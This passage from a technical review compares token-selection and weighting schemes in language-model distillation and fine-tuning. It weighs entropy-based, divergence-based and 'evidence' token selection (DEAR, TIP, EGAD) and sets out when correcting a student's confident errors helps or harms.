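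Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 44.4 to 51.8, and the gain held over three training seeds. A version scaled to match the original gradient size reached 52.6, so larger updates do not explain the gain. With three other teacher-student pairs, the gain was only 1.0 to 2.1 points.

Ordinary distillation may add to the problem. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) found that about 74% of a distilled student's tokens had an entropy below 0.1 nats, compared with 57% of the teacher's, so focusing the loss on high-entropy tokens would miss more of the student's predictions.

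Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*. Giving extra weight to tokens to which the student gave low probability raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy on the AMC 2023 competition from 39.4% to 43.1%. It also beat extra weight on confident tokens, but a larger student got worse on AIME 2025. They acknowledge that their controls, which included shuffled weights, don't fully separate the choice of tokens from a general benefit of uneven weighting. When Cao and colleagues tested the same weights, the average changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 points across four set-ups. Emphasising unlikely tokens therefore looks like the weaker idea, though Shao and colleagues confirm that entropy is a poor guide to the gradient. The 10% of tokens with the largest gaps between teacher and student accounted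 for 75% of the gradient, compared with 42% for the 10% with the highest entropy.

### Decisions and the evidence behind them

A distilled student may write "Let us try factoring" at the right moment and then get the factors wrong. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Evidence*, argue that entropy finds the decisions in a solution and misses the intermediate steps that justify them, which they call evidence. Their method, DEAR, chooses tokens in two stages:

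1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest student entropy, as decisions.
2. Score each remaining token by how closely the student's internal state there resembles its state at the most similar decision. Increase the score where the teacher disagrees, and keep the top 20%.

The similarity condition is there because disagreement alone also picks up differences of style and the after-effects of earlier mistakes.

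Across six mathematics benchmarks, adding evidence to decisions gave a small but consistent benefit, raising the average from 18.8 to 19.9, from 20.0 to 21.6 and from 48.2 to 49.1 on the three pairs of models. Training on decisions alone was no better overall than full training, gaining 0.5 and 0.8 points on two pairs and losing 1.1 on the third. An ablation on the first pair gives little support to the two-part score, which averaged 20.1, compared with 19.7 for similarity alone and 19.4 for disagreement alone.

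A few months earlier, a student's blog post, *Beyond the Fork* (Cui, 2025), had suggested that confident tokens hide errors. It questioned the claim that the most uncertain fifth of tokens drives reasoning. Cui compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher on over 300,000 tokens from hard MATH problems. Many tokens had almost no entropy but a large divergence between the two models, and these tokens were more common in wrong answers. Cui did no training, so this is a correlation. Several of the tokens with the largest divergence were formatting marks or opening words such as "To" and "First", which may only show that the two models write differently.

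The worked examples in *TIP* also show that a teacher's disagreement is not always a correction. In one, the student gives 99.8% probability to repeating the variable k from the question, which is hardly an error. The teacher's top prediction is the number 2, but it still gives k 30%. In another, the student writes 190 for a sum that equals 200. The teacher's most likely last digit is 6, which would make 196, but no last digit can correct the answer because the mistake is the 9 before it.

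The teacher's entropy might help identify unreliable targets, but Xu and colleagues found that it was close to zero nearly everywhere for their teachers in mathematics. It may vary more in open-ended text. *EGAD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to emphasise the teacher's confident predictions early in training and its uncertain ones later. On five instruction-following tests, the resulting student models beat those trained with every other distillation method tried. However, *EGAD* also adjusts the temperature and matches internal features, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement.

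### When the same tokens help and when they harm

EAFT suppresses tokens where the model is confident and the label differs from its prediction, while distillation seems to benefit from emphasising them. The targets are different, since a fine-tuning label is a single token but the teacher gives a whole distribution for each token of the student's own text. If the student's token is also a good choice, the teacher can give it some probability.

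Correcting confident errors can help even when the teacher is imperfect, but labels that are mostly arbitrary or mistaken do harm. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the target 0.01, and training moves both to 0.5. If the target is right, the loss falls by 3.91. If the model was right, the loss rises by 0.68. The change therefore lowers the expected loss when the target is right in more than about 15% of such conflicts. But if training goes further and reverses the model's top choice, accuracy improves only when the target is right more than half of the time.

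The results of Cao and colleagues fit this account. When they scored the same student text with two teachers, their loss gave confident tokens nearly the same share of the gradient with both, 47% to 49%. Yet accuracy rose 7.4 points with one teacher and 1.0 with the other. Confident tokens got the stronger push in both cases, so the quality of the corrections probably made the difference, though the paper's analysis of that quality was inconclusive.

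EAFT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was in general ability, while Xu and colleagues tested only the skills they were training. A student trained only on its confident errors may forget other things. Testing its general knowledge and instruction following before and after distillation would show whether it does.
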